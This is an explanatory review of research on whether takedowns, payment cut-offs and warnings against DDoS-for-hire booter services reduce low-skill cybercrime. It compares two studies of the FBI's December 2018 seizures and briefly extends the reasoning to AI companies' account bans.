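# Do interventions against service providers reduce low-skill cybercrime?

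## Low-skill cybercrime and the providers it depends on

Commodity cybercrime is crime that people commit with cheap, ready-made tools or rented services that need little skill. Low-skill offenders cannot build these tools or services themselves, so they depend on suppliers, who need a website, a server and a way to take money. Police can disrupt any of these, or a company can refuse to provide them. The dispute is over whether offenders then give up or switch to another supplier, a response criminologists call displacement.

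The best evidence is on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a connection or website with traffic until it stops working. These attacks are cheap to buy and, unusually for a crime, fairly easy to count.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s as a small population of skilled enthusiasts who wrote their own tools. Larger communities formed during the 1990s, with beginners (called "skids") who used other people's tools and barely understood them. Those tools were hard to use, so people also began selling help with setting them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to keep the tools and charge for their use. In this model, called cybercrime-as-a-service, the customer pays for a result and the seller does the technical work.

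### One purchase, step by step

A booter is a website that sells DDoS attacks by subscription. The name comes from "booting" a computer off the internet, as the US Attorney's office explains in Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026). Many booters call themselves "stressers" and claim that customers are testing their own networks. Running a booter and buying an attack are both illegal in most countries.

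A month's subscription to a booter typically costs $10 to $20, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). The Record's *Four arrested in latest 'PowerOFF' DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2026) reports that an FBI agent paid $45 for a month on one booter, which allowed up to three targets at a time and 40 minutes per attack. The same site's top plan cost $950 a month. The cheap plans can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server, but not a major website.

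A teenager who wants to throw a rival out of an online game first depends on a provider that helps them find a booter. When Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) studied the trade in *Stress Testing the Booters*, people could find booters with an ordinary web search, and booters also advertised on underground forums. HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, had a whole section for them until October 2016. Operators have since moved much of their promotion to channels on the messaging services Telegram and Discord. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that booters have almost disappeared from search results since Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) sent Google a series of removal requests in 2024.

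The operator of a booter site buys its web address from a domain registrar, as any shop would. Namecheap had registered 40 of the 49 booter domains that the FBI seized in December 2022. Booter sites also usually use a protection service such as Cloudflare, which filters out attack traffic before it reaches its customers' servers. Booters need this protection because rival booters attack them. The service also hides the location of their servers from the public, though not from police who make a legal request to the protection company.

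Booters also depend on payment providers. Early booters took PayPal, and Karami and colleagues' data from three booters suggest how much this mattered. At two that accepted PayPal at least some of the time, 15% and 23% of registered users bought a subscription. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% did. Lizard Stresser had also been in the news, so many people may have signed up out of curiosity, and the gap cannot be due entirely to the payment method. Still, 42 of its 225 support tickets came from people asking to pay by PayPal, one of them because "I don't have bitcoins". Most booters now take cryptocurrency.

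After subscribing, the teenager types the rival's internet address into a form, chooses a duration, typically five to ten minutes, and presses a button. The website forwards the order to a back-end server, which the operator usually rents from a hosting company.

Some booters have no attack servers of their own. They pass orders to a larger booter through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to a service) and resell its capacity. Vu and colleagues could see part of this wholesale trade because software kept sending orders to booter domains after police had seized them. Of those automated sessions, 97% were meant for just ten booters. The number of booter websites therefore overstates the number of independent producers behind them.

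The last providers in the chain do not know they are taking part. They own badly configured machines around the internet. The back-end server sends requests to these machines, which flood the rival's connection with replies.

### How an amplification attack works, and how researchers count them

This technique is a UDP amplification attack. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) is a simple way of sending data that does not check whether the sender's address is genuine. The booter's server sends many small requests with the victim's address forged as the return address, and each machine that receives a request sends a much larger reply to the victim. Thomas, Clayton and Beresford (2017) note in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* that an attacker who sends one gigabit a second can direct many tens of gigabits a second at the target. The method also hides the attacker, because the victim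 sees only the machines that replied.

Researchers can observe reflected denial-of-service attacks because attackers must scan the internet for machines that will reply, and they cannot easily tell a real one from a decoy. Thomas and colleagues ran a network of such decoys, called honeypots, with a median of 65 in operation. When an attacker uses a honeypot, the forged requests it receives carry the victim's address, so the researchers learn who is under attack and when, but not who ordered the attack. The honeypots answered the first few requests and then stopped replying, so victims received slightly less traffic than they would have without the honeypots. The researchers recorded an attack when any honeypot received more than five packets aimed at the same victim, and they treated it as over after 15 minutes without further packets.

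Honeypots recorded 5.18 million UDP reflection attacks in the 1,010 days from July 2014. Judging by the overlap between what different honeypots caught, this was an estimated 85.1% to 96.6% of all such attacks. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

That figure needs care because honeypots miss some attacks. Collier and colleagues compared the honeypot records with the attack log of one large booter, Webstresser. For three common attack types, the honeypots had caught 97% of the logged attacks. Across all the types whose names suggested UDP reflection, they had caught 33%, mainly because a single type made up about 70% of those orders and the honeypots had recorded 9% of it. Working out what a booter means by the name of an attack type is partly guesswork. The honeypots do not record attacks that go straight from the attacker's machines to the victim. These may be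 gaining in importance. Woollacott (2026), in *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'*, reports that DDoS attacks are becoming fewer but stronger, and attributes the added strength to botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and hijacked cloud servers.

Booters' own websites provide a second count of attacks. About three-quarters of booters advertise a running total, and researchers have recorded these totals every week since late 2017. Operators have reason to exaggerate, and one started its count at 150,000. But Collier and colleagues found that the totals of the ten busiest booters varied as real counts do, and that large drops appeared at the same times as in the honeypot data. Because they agree, the two sources together are better evidence of trends than either alone.

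### Who the buyers are

The best data on booter users comes from the domain seizures of December 2022 and May 2023. Police redirected the seized domains to a warning page hosted by Vu and colleagues, who logged 2.7 million sessions by the end of July 2023. Only 2.28% of those sessions came through public proxies, which conceal a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. By comparison, more than 60% of transactions at services that launder cryptocurrency by mixing it go through anonymising connections. Many of the 2.7 million sessions were automated, but even if humans made all the proxied sessions, proxies would account for under 4% of human sessions.

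Vu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the customers are technically unskilled and take no basic precautions, which is probably right. But all the visits took place after a well-publicised police operation, when careful offenders had good reason to stay away, so the log may over-represent careless ones. About 78% of the visits came from PCs and 20% from phones, which would fit a clientele of gamers. Of some 653,000 IP addresses, three-quarters visited only one seized domain. The rest tried at least two, so a sizeable minority knew of an alternative.

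Evidence on users' age is weaker because nobody has surveyed buyers. It comes from court cases and from police, who believe that most users are minors and tend to pursue operators instead. Collier and colleagues list several young defendants, including a 17-year-old who admitted a DDoS attack after an operation against Lizard Stresser's customers, and a 19-year-old who ran a booter that reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks. The targets are also consistent with young users. Karami and colleagues found that most were home connections and gaming servers, and teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams. Many users wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal.

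Few people get rich from low-skill cybercrime. Asylum Stresser, one of the three booters that Karami and colleagues examined, averaged about $2,000 a month while launching about 483,000 attacks in a year and a half.

### Criminal services and legitimate companies

Booters exist to commit crimes, and so do many other rented services. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes a market in ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's data for extortion), password-stealing programs and stolen accounts. Phobos, a ransomware service whose alleged leaders police have since arrested, let customers tailor an attack with minimal technical expertise. Criminals also trade drugs and stolen data on darknet markets, which run on anonymity networks. One of them, Archetyp, had more than 600,000 users when police dismantled it in June 2025.

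By contrast, nearly all customers of PayPal, Namecheap, Cloudflare and Google are law-abiding, and the offenders among them are breaking the company's own rules. Police cannot sensibly close such a firm, but they can ask it to help, and it can drop a customer without waiting for a court. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) lists PayPal, Cloudflare, Google and Amazon Web Services among the companies that assisted with seizures of booter domains in April 2026. Such a provider is a chokepoint if many offenders depend on it, or on it and a few others, and cannot easily replace it.

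Some cases fall in between. "Bullet-proof" hosting companies rent out servers like any other host but routinely ignore complaints and judicial requests. HackForums is a public discussion site, and most of its members have not been shown to be criminals, but for years it was the main marketplace for booters.

AI companies are service providers, like PayPal and Cloudflare. A hosted AI model runs on its developer's own computers, and customers send it requests through a website or an API without receiving the model itself. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban users who break its rules, and apply guardrails, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer has no account to close. Hughes and colleagues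 found that offenders who had taken up AI mostly used mainstream commercial products, though beginners got little from them that ready-made scripts did not already provide.

### Takedowns, cut-offs and warnings

A takedown is the seizure or shutdown of a criminal service's domains, servers or accounts, usually by police. Researchers have studied the FBI's seizures of December 2022 most closely, and many of those booters were back within days. In September 2026, the Justice Department seized the domains of NightmareStresser. It had already seized one of that booter's domains in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

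In a cut-off, a legitimate company stops serving offenders. PayPal did this when it closed booters' accounts, which reduced their income and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. An AI company's account ban is also a cut-off.

Warnings, or deterrence messaging, target a service's customers rather than the service itself. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling young people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Police have also visited registered users at home. The NCA later set up fake booters that showed visitors a warning after they registered. By April 2026, the authorities were also posting warnings on the blockchains used for booter payments (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026).

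Real operations combine these methods. The seizures of December 2022 relied on Namecheap and Cloudflare to suspend and redirect the domains, and they coincided with arrests, search adverts and the NCA's fake booters. The owner of HackForums chose to close its booter section, but did so just after a telephone call with an FBI agent. When attacks fall after events like these, it is hard to tell which part caused the drop.

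## Three views of what pressure on providers achieves

Researchers and police officers explain these drops, and the recoveries that usually follow, in three ways. In the concentration view, a criminal market comes to depend on a few suppliers and the few people who keep them running, so pressure on them reaches many offenders at once. In the displacement view, sellers and customers move and most of the crime continues. In the friction view, no action ends a market, but repeated pressure makes it harder to find, trust and use, and casual customers give up first. People can hold more than one of these views, and several researchers have argued for both concentration and friction.

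### Concentration: few suppliers, bored staff

Large operations have an economic advantage in online crime. Clayton, Moore and Christin (2015) point out in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* that most of a criminal enterprise's costs come at the start. Once someone has written malware and worked out how to spread it, infecting each further victim costs almost nothing. Specialists also work more cheaply than generalists, buyers go where the sellers already are, and newcomers lack the expertise to compete.

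Booters also concentrate because few people can keep one working. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, draw on eleven interviews with booter operators and on posts from hacking forums and chat channels. They describe how a successful new booter attracts more customers than its staff can handle. Its servers fail, and customers decide the site is a scam and go to a competitor. The few booters that stay up grow, and new sellers find it easier to resell a large booter's capacity than to build their own. One operator got 70% of their attack power from other sites, and another had lost count of the booters that relied on theirs. About fifty booters are active at any one time, but only the ten largest carry out attacks in significant numbers, according to Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*.

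Each large booter depends on a server manager, who rents the servers, keeps them running, tries not to attract the attention of hosting companies, and moves everything when a host throws the booter out. The work is dull, and competent people rarely want it. Hackers give it little respect and notice it only when something breaks. Some operators like the job at first because they can play video games while doing it. One operator spent almost a year scanning for usable machines and filtering the results every four hours, then "lost all motivation" and left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the courts.

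Collier and colleagues therefore propose that police ask instead, "how boring and laborious can we make this work before people quit?" By this reasoning, a takedown that an operator can undo in a day is still worth doing, because somebody has to spend that day setting up the site again. Arresting a well-known seller may achieve less, because lieutenants and competitors are ready to take over and a crackdown can give a scattered community a common enemy.

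The 2021 study calls this kind of police action infrastructural policing, which means targeting the infrastructure that supports a criminal market and the small number of people who maintain it. The study traces the idea to the FBI's work against organised crime and drug trafficking, where agents went after transport, accounting and money laundering as well as the bosses. FBI agents interviewed for the study wanted to end booter operators' sense of impunity, including the pretence that they were selling a legal service. After the seizures of December 2018, a number of server managers quit. Booters that had resold those managers' capacity could no longer deliver attacks, and their customers accused them of fraud.

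Not every cluster of criminals is a chokepoint, however. Clayton and colleagues propose four checks before anyone acts on one:

1. Is the concentration real? PhishTank, a public list of fraudulent websites that many researchers use, held only about 40% of all such sites but every one that imitated PayPal. Studies that relied on it overstated how far fraudsters concentrated on PayPal.
2. Is there a structural reason for it? Criminals find it hard to take card payments, which is why spam sellers depended on a handful of banks. If they share a domain registrar only because it is cheap, they can leave, and police may then find them harder to track.
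3. What will the criminals do next? The action works only if a substitute is hard to find or costly to use.
4. Will anybody carry it out? Police may have other priorities, and the company concerned may refuse.

The argument from boredom also has a weakness, because bored people do not always give up crime. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker whom *Wired* profiled in 2020, ran botnets and a hosting service with "whiny customers", and grew tired of both within a year. He moved on to writing better malware, and only later to security work. Collier and colleagues regard Hutchins as an exception, because few people who run such services have the skill to progress.

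### Displacement: the customers are still there

A takedown removes a seller, but its customers still want the service. A new domain costs a few dollars, anyone can copy the code for a booter website from the internet, and customers can search for another seller. Vu and colleagues, who are not pessimistic about takedowns, accept that arresting one operator tends to help competitors. After the December 2018 seizures, a single surviving booter came to account for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

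Clayton and colleagues collected similar cases from other markets. Overnight, the registry for China's .cn addresses began checking buyers' identities, limited how many addresses each person could register, and raised the price tenfold from about a dollar. Spammers almost stopped registering .cn addresses and bought Russian .ru ones instead. When the registrar eNom began disabling the addresses of fake pharmacies, the owners moved others to rival registrars before eNom could reach them. After police closed Silk Road, the first large darknet market, several imitators replaced it, which made the trade harder to shut down.

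Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly for crimes such as burglary. A burglar who meets a locked door can try another street, time of day, kind of target, way in, or type of crime. Someone else may also take the opportunity the burglar gave up. If people offend because of a fixed disposition, prevention can only move crime around.

The main alternative is rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that make a crime suit a particular offender, such as the skill it takes and what it pays. Offenders are most likely to switch when the substitute shares those features or when they already know it, as *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) also notes. This makes the displacement view especially strong for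 booters. A burglar may not know how to commit card fraud, but a booter customer can switch to another booter with much the same form, price and button.

The evidence from offline crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement was uncommon, and where it happened it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. Sometimes crime also fell among targets the project had not covered, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders do not seem to need a fixed amount of crime. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. POP Center's *Step 12*, from a guide for police analysts, argues that bank robbers, too, can live on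 less if robbery becomes harder.

These findings show that displacement is not inevitable, but they are weak evidence of how much occurs online. Most concern movement between physical places, where a thief who goes elsewhere spends time and enters unfamiliar territory, whereas a booter's customer has to do little more than type a different address.

### Friction: a worse place to shop

People who hold the friction view concede much of this. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the research by Vu and colleagues, acknowledges that operators replace their domains within hours and that attacks recover within weeks. It treats eliminating booters as unlikely, but says it would be a win if they went from being a casual tool for teenagers and gamers to a niche service for committed criminals.

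To buy an attack, a beginner has to find a booter, trust it and manage to pay. Booters became harder to find when they lost the HackForums section and most search results, and harder to pay when they lost PayPal. Trust is already fragile because customers pay anonymous sellers and cannot complain to anyone if the attack never happens. When police closed the booter Webstresser in 2018, its users lost their accounts and any money left in them, and had to work out which remaining sellers were honest. The NCA's fake booters also made customers worry that the next site might be run by the police.

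These obstacles might stop a 15-year-old who has just lost a game, though none would stop a determined extortionist. Collier and colleagues found in their 2021 study that booters depend on large numbers of young people who buy a few attacks and then lose interest. Because the market has to keep replacing these customers, it can shrink when fewer beginners enter, even if every regular customer stays. The NCA aimed its search adverts at this point of entry. Attacks rise during school holidays and at Christmas, so even a short disruption at those times prevents more of them.

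The main objection is that friction removes only the least dangerous offenders. The FBI agents whom Collier and colleagues interviewed would reply that some serious offenders start with booters, so turning beginners away prevents worse crimes later. That is plausible, but showing it would require following individuals for years. Friction also requires repeated police action, and it is hard to test because a quick rebound after every takedown would be expected under both the friction view and the displacement view. Only the long-run trend could separate the two, and many other things affect that trend.

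### The arithmetic

The three views rest on different guesses about a few numbers. Let *s* be the share of all offences that depend on the targeted supplier, and *d* the fraction of its customers who move elsewhere. If every customer offends equally often, offending falls by *s*(1 − *d*). For example, if the supplier has half the market (*s* = 0.5) and loses 40% of its customers to rivals (*d* = 0.4), offending falls by 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

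A fall also has to last. If offending drops by a fraction *r* for *w* weeks, the action prevents *r* × *w*/52 of a year's offences, assuming that they are spread evenly over the year. Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Fall in offending | Duration | Share of a year's offences prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the market, 40% of customers move | 30% | 6 weeks | 3.5% |
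| Half the market, 90% of customers move | 5% | 6 weeks | 0.6% |
| Half the market, 40% move, slower recovery | 30% | 26 weeks | 15% |
| Four actions a year, each as effective as the last | 30% each time | 4 × 6 weeks | 13.8% |
| Four actions a year, each half as effective as the last | 30%, 15%, 7.5%, 3.75% | 4 × 6 weeks | 6.5% |

Those who stress concentration expect a large *s*, and reselling makes it larger than a provider's direct share of customers suggests. A booter that has 20% of customers and supplies resellers who serve another 30% has an *s* of 0.5. Those who stress displacement expect *d* to be close to 1, either immediately or within weeks as sellers return. The friction view depends on whether repeated actions wear down the market or operators learn to cope with them (the last two rows of the table).

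The formula leaves out some effects. Customers of other suppliers may also be scared into stopping, which is the online version of diffusion of benefits. If a fraction *c* of them stop, offending falls by a further (1 − *s*)*c*. With *c* at 0.1, the 30% reduction in the first case becomes 35%. Customer turnover makes the reduction smaller. Where most customers stay only briefly, most of those who would have bought an attack six months later never used the seized site and only need to find one that works.

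### Extending the views to AI companies

These researchers were writing about booters, spam and burglary, so their views apply to AI companies only by analogy. The argument about concentration is strongest if low-skill offenders need a leading model. Few companies can afford to train one, which is the kind of structural reason that Clayton and colleagues look for. Anyone who resells access to such a model depends on the developer, much as a small booter depends on a large one, and one account ban could cut off all of the reseller's customers. But if an older or weaker model is good enough for these offenders, the concentration is only a matter of convenience. The argument about boredom applies poorly to AI companies, because their engineers have legitimate jobs and will not quit over an account ban. Only the resellers, who must keep replacing closed accounts, are likely to burn out.

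Under the displacement view, a banned user would open another account, try another company or download an open-weight model. The user could also do without AI. For example, a booter's customer can fill in a form without a chatbot's help.

On the friction view, refusals and bans work if they put off people who would have tried something once on a whim. Running an open-weight model takes suitable equipment and some patience, which the least committed may lack. Someone could remove that barrier by running the model for them and charging a subscription, as earlier sellers did with hacking tools, but that seller would be open to the same pressure as a booter.

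Here the fall is *a* × *s*(1 − *d*), where *a* is the share of offences that require AI. If one offence in ten requires AI, the 30% fall in the first example becomes 3%.

### What divides them

The size and duration of the effects are the easiest points to settle, at least for booters, because researchers can count attacks before and after an action. A deep fall in attacks lasting months would support the concentration view, while a quick rebound would support the displacement view unless repeated actions had lowered the underlying trend.

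Counting attacks does not show where the customers went. If traffic to the surviving booters rises by as much as traffic to the seized ones fell, *d* is close to 1. If it rises by less, some customers have stopped or switched to something nobody is measuring.

The displacement view depends on persistent demand, which warning campaigns can test because they leave the sellers alone. A fall in attacks after a campaign would suggest that some customers were never very committed. The friction view depends on there being many such customers.

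The dispute over AI begins with whether low-skill offenders gain much from it. If they gain little, even perfectly enforced bans would prevent little of their crime. Otherwise, the main question is whether open-weight models give them the same help.

All three views also depend on somebody applying the pressure, and companies often have little reason to. Domain registrars lose nothing when a customer registers a misspelling of a popular web address to catch careless typists, so they have little incentive to spend money preventing it. Police forces that promote officers for the number of cases they solve may prefer many small takedowns to a single action against an important payment processor. Sometimes a comparison with competitors is enough to make a company act. Clayton and colleagues recount how researchers measured the proportion of infected customers at the major Dutch internet providers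 and found that it was much higher at two of them. Employees at both persuaded their managers to spend more on cleaning up infections, and within months the two were doing as well as the others or better.

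## Measuring an intervention: two studies of the December 2018 seizures

On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains, and US prosecutors announced charges against three alleged operators. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that attacks then fell by about 32% for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna et al., 2019) found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of attacks. The results differ mostly because the studies counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

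The operation was good to study because it happened on a single day and hit booters that worked. FBI agents had found at least 60 booters operating between June and December, Krebs on Security reported, and they seized those that could launch strong attacks on the agents' own test sites. One of the booters, Quantum Stresser, had more than 80,000 subscriptions dating back to 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Charges Filed in Los Angeles and Alaska*. Some of the seized domains were duplicates and others belonged to booters that were already down, so the operation closed seven services by Collier and colleagues' count and eight by Vu and colleagues'. The department also listed the University of Cambridge, where most of Collier's team worked, among those who had assisted, so the team were not complete outsiders, though this does not make their numbers wrong.

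### What each team counted

Collier and colleagues used five years of data from the Cambridge honeypots run by Thomas and colleagues, and about 18 months of the booters' own running totals. The two series are only moderately correlated from week to week (0.47), but both dropped sharply after the seizures.

The honeypots did not record direct attacks, which became a problem during the study. From March 2019 the booters' counters kept rising while the honeypot counts levelled off, and Collier and colleagues believed that booters were moving to botnets. The counters cover every type of attack, but only some booters publish them, and Webstresser did not.

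Kopp and colleagues used flow records, which summarize network traffic by listing how many packets one address sent to another and when, but not what the packets contained. The records came from an internet exchange point (a facility where networks hand traffic to one another) and two internet service providers. The larger provider's records covered only 12 to 30 December, so the comparison of the weeks before and after the seizures uses only the exchange and the smaller provider.

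To learn how to recognise attacks in this traffic, the team paid four booters to attack its own servers between April and September 2018. The FBI later seized two of these booters. The most reliable attacks abused the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks. Almost 99% of the NTP attack packets were either 486 or 490 bytes long, whereas more than half of the NTP packets crossing the exchange were under 200 bytes and probably harmless. The team therefore counted a system as under attack if it received NTP packets of more than 200 bytes from more than ten machines, at over one gigabit a second.

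Flow records can include attacks that never touch a honeypot, but this filter discards small ones. The cheap attacks the team bought averaged 1.4 gigabits a second, and about 81% of the traffic in the team's NTP attacks arrived over a paid link to another network, not through the exchange's shared connections. If other victims' traffic splits the same way, a typical cheap attack would appear at the exchange as roughly 0.3 gigabits a second, and the filter would discard it.

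### From a coefficient to a percentage

Collier and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that compares counts after an event with the counts expected from the earlier trend and season. Medical researchers often use it to evaluate laws that affect a whole population at once. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They extend the pre-ban trend in hospital admissions for acute heart problems past the start of the ban to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the ban. Actual admissions were 11% below that estimate.

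Attack counts need a more elaborate model because they grow, change with the school calendar and jump about. The simplest model for counts, Poisson regression, assumes that the variance equals the average. Attack counts vary much more than that, and a Poisson model would make the results look more certain than they are. Collier and colleagues therefore used negative binomial regression, which has an extra parameter for the additional variation. They fitted it to weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

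log(expected attacks in week *t*) = 10.289 + 0.010 × *t* + month + Easter + interventions

The "month" term allows counts to be higher in some months than others, and Easter has its own term because its date moves. Each intervention term is zero except during the weeks when the intervention supposedly had an effect. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the count, adding a term multiplies the count by a fixed factor. The trend of 0.010 means growth of about 1% a week, or 68% a year.

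The coefficient for the December 2018 seizures is −0.393. Since *e* to the power of −0.393 is about 0.675, this means a fall in attacks of about 32%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.469 to −0.316, or falls of 37% to 27%. In week 130, ignoring the month and Easter terms, the model predicts about 108,000 attacks without the seizures and 73,000 with them. If the estimate is right, a reduction of this size over ten weeks prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

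### Choosing the dips first

The result depends on the counterfactual line, and the way Collier and colleagues drew it is open to criticism. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance when an effect should start and what shape it should take, because using the outcome data to choose makes them more likely to mistake random variation for an effect. Collier and colleagues instead looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the modelled level and added a separate term for each. In their conference slides, they describe adding variables "for all big drops, keep significant ones". They then matched the five drops they kept to publicised events.

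These five dips cover 37 weeks, about a quarter of the series. Because the model gives each dip its own term, it estimates the expected level from the remaining, busier weeks, which makes the dips look deeper. The significance tests also overstate the evidence for the dips, because they assume the weeks weren't chosen for being low.

The matches are probably not luck, however. The study's timeline has 12 dated events in the modelled period, five of which line up with the five dips. If the dips had started in random weeks, each would have had about a one in six chance of beginning within a fortnight after one of the events, so it would be very unlikely for all five to match. But this rough calculation assumes that events and attack levels have no other connection, which may not hold because police choose when to act, often just before Christmas.

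### The problem with Christmas

Vu and colleagues note that attack counts quite commonly fall around Christmas, although the Justice Department's announcement described it as a period "historically plagued by prolific DDoS attacks in the gaming world".

Month terms in a model should account for an ordinary holiday dip, but Collier and colleagues had almost no data from which to estimate one. Their study covers three Christmases, and each falls inside one of the five dips. They attribute the dip at the first Christmas to the closure of HackForums' booter section, the second to the sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, and the third to the seizures. Any ordinary holiday dip would therefore count as an effect of the interventions.

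Later work by Vu and colleagues offers a kind of placebo test because its models of four datasets also estimate an "effect" for Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. In the Cambridge honeypot data, which Collier and colleagues also used, attacks were 37% below the expected level that Christmas. They were 39% below it at Christmas 2022, just after that month's seizures.

The other three datasets show smaller changes. AmpPot, a separate honeypot network, recorded 24% more reflection attacks than expected at Christmas 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. Netscout, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, recorded an 18% fall in UDP attacks, and the booters' own counters fell by 9%, which was not quite significant. 2021 was also an unusual year, because attacks recorded by both honeypot networks were declining from late 2021 until the middle of 2022.

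Christmas could therefore explain much of the fall in attacks in the first few weeks in 2018, but it does not easily explain why attacks stayed low until the end of February. The booters' counters also fell abruptly when the seizures closed two of the three largest booters. The seizures probably reduced attacks, but 32% is better read as an upper estimate than as the middle of the plausible range.

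### Why the flow records showed no fall at victims

Kopp and colleagues made a simpler comparison. They added up the packets for each day and used Welch's test to compare the 30 days before the seizures with the 30 days after, then repeated the test with 40 days on each side.

Requests sent to reflectors fell sharply. At the exchange, 30-day traffic to servers running memcached, a program that speeds up websites and can be abused to produce very large replies, dropped to 23% of its earlier level. At the smaller provider, it dropped to 7%, NTP requests dropped to 40%, and requests to domain name servers fell by more than a fifth, though these did not fall at the exchange. But traffic from reflectors to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under NTP attack.

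Kopp and colleagues concluded that seizing booters' websites does not help victims, because the reflectors stay online and other attackers can use them. In APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary for network engineers, Kopp wrote, slightly more cautiously, that the reflectors "probably" remained online. The team also found that one seized booter had a new, working domain, which accepted their old login and entered a list of the million most visited websites three days after the seizures.

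Collier and colleagues objected that a study of a few months cannot account for seasonal variation. A bigger problem with the comparison is that, in their model, attacks were already low before the seizures. One of the model's five dips, which they linked to the sentencing of a man behind the Mirai botnet, began in late October 2018 and lasted eight weeks, until the seizures, with attacks 40% below the expected level. Kopp and colleagues' "before" period lies entirely within that dip, so they compared one unusually quiet period with another. By Collier and colleagues' coefficients, trend and season aside, attacks were about 13% *higher* after the seizures than in the weeks before (exp(0.516 − 0.393) = 1.13), so a simple before-and-after comparison would not be expected to find a fall.

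This explains Kopp and colleagues' result, but it also weakens the case for a 32% effect. That figure is right only if attacks would have returned to their old trend in the week of 19 December had the FBI done nothing. Whatever had kept them low since October might have continued. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that other events may have been disrupting the market in that period.

The teams also measured different things. Collier and colleagues counted attacks, so a brief attack on a teenager's home connection counted as much as a huge one. Kopp and colleagues used traffic totals, which depend mostly on the largest attacks. One target in their data received 602 gigabits a second at its peak, as much as about 400 of the cheap attacks they had bought, so a fall in cheap attacks could fail to show up in the totals. When they counted victims, they included only NTP attacks, while the fall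 Collier and colleagues saw was mainly in attacks using LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries, and to a lesser extent in those using domain name servers.

Finally, Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in traffic to victims, but traffic may still have fallen. They report whether each test was significant but give no range of effects for this traffic, so readers cannot tell whether the data rule out a drop of 10% or 30%.

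### Differences between countries

Collier and colleagues also fitted separate models for attacks on seven countries. They used the victim's country as a proxy for the attacker's, because most targets are gamers and gamers tend to attack people in their own region.

| Country attacked | Change after the December 2018 seizures | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −49% | 9 weeks |
| Russia | −33% | 9 weeks |
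| Germany | −28% | 8 weeks |
| United Kingdom | −27% | 9 weeks |
| Poland | −23% | 3 weeks |
| Netherlands | −16% | 8 weeks |
| France | −1% (not significant) | none |

Collier and colleagues see this variation as evidence that the seizures caused the fall. French teenagers also have a Christmas holiday, so a purely seasonal dip should have appeared in France too. The largest fall was in the United States, where the FBI made its arrests and the news coverage was presumably heaviest.

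However, they explained the pattern only after seeing it. They suggest that France has its own French-language booters, which would shield it from operations against English-language ones. But after HackForums, an English-language forum, closed its booter section, attacks on France fell by 52%, the largest fall among the seven countries. They also write in their discussion that attacks on Russia did not fall significantly after the seizures, although they estimate a significant 33% fall. France is a reason to doubt that Christmas explains everything, but the ranking of the other countries is weak evidence.

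### How far the data sources disagree

The disagreement between the two teams turned out to be typical. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten datasets covering 2019 to mid-2023, and researchers from both teams took part. The datasets came from honeypots, companies that defend against attacks, an internet exchange, and network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused internet addresses. When an attacker forges random return addresses, some of the victim's replies reach these blocks.

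Over the whole period, reflection attacks rose in Netscout's data, fell at the exchange and in the Cambridge honeypots, and stayed level in the data from AmpPot and from Akamai, another protection company. The significant correlations between the weekly series for these attacks ranged from 0.17 to 0.59, and the Cambridge honeypots had no significant correlation with Netscout or Akamai. Published reports from companies that sell protection do not resolve these differences. Hiesgen and colleagues read 24 of them and found that few explained their methods clearly and that some picked figures to make attacks look worse.

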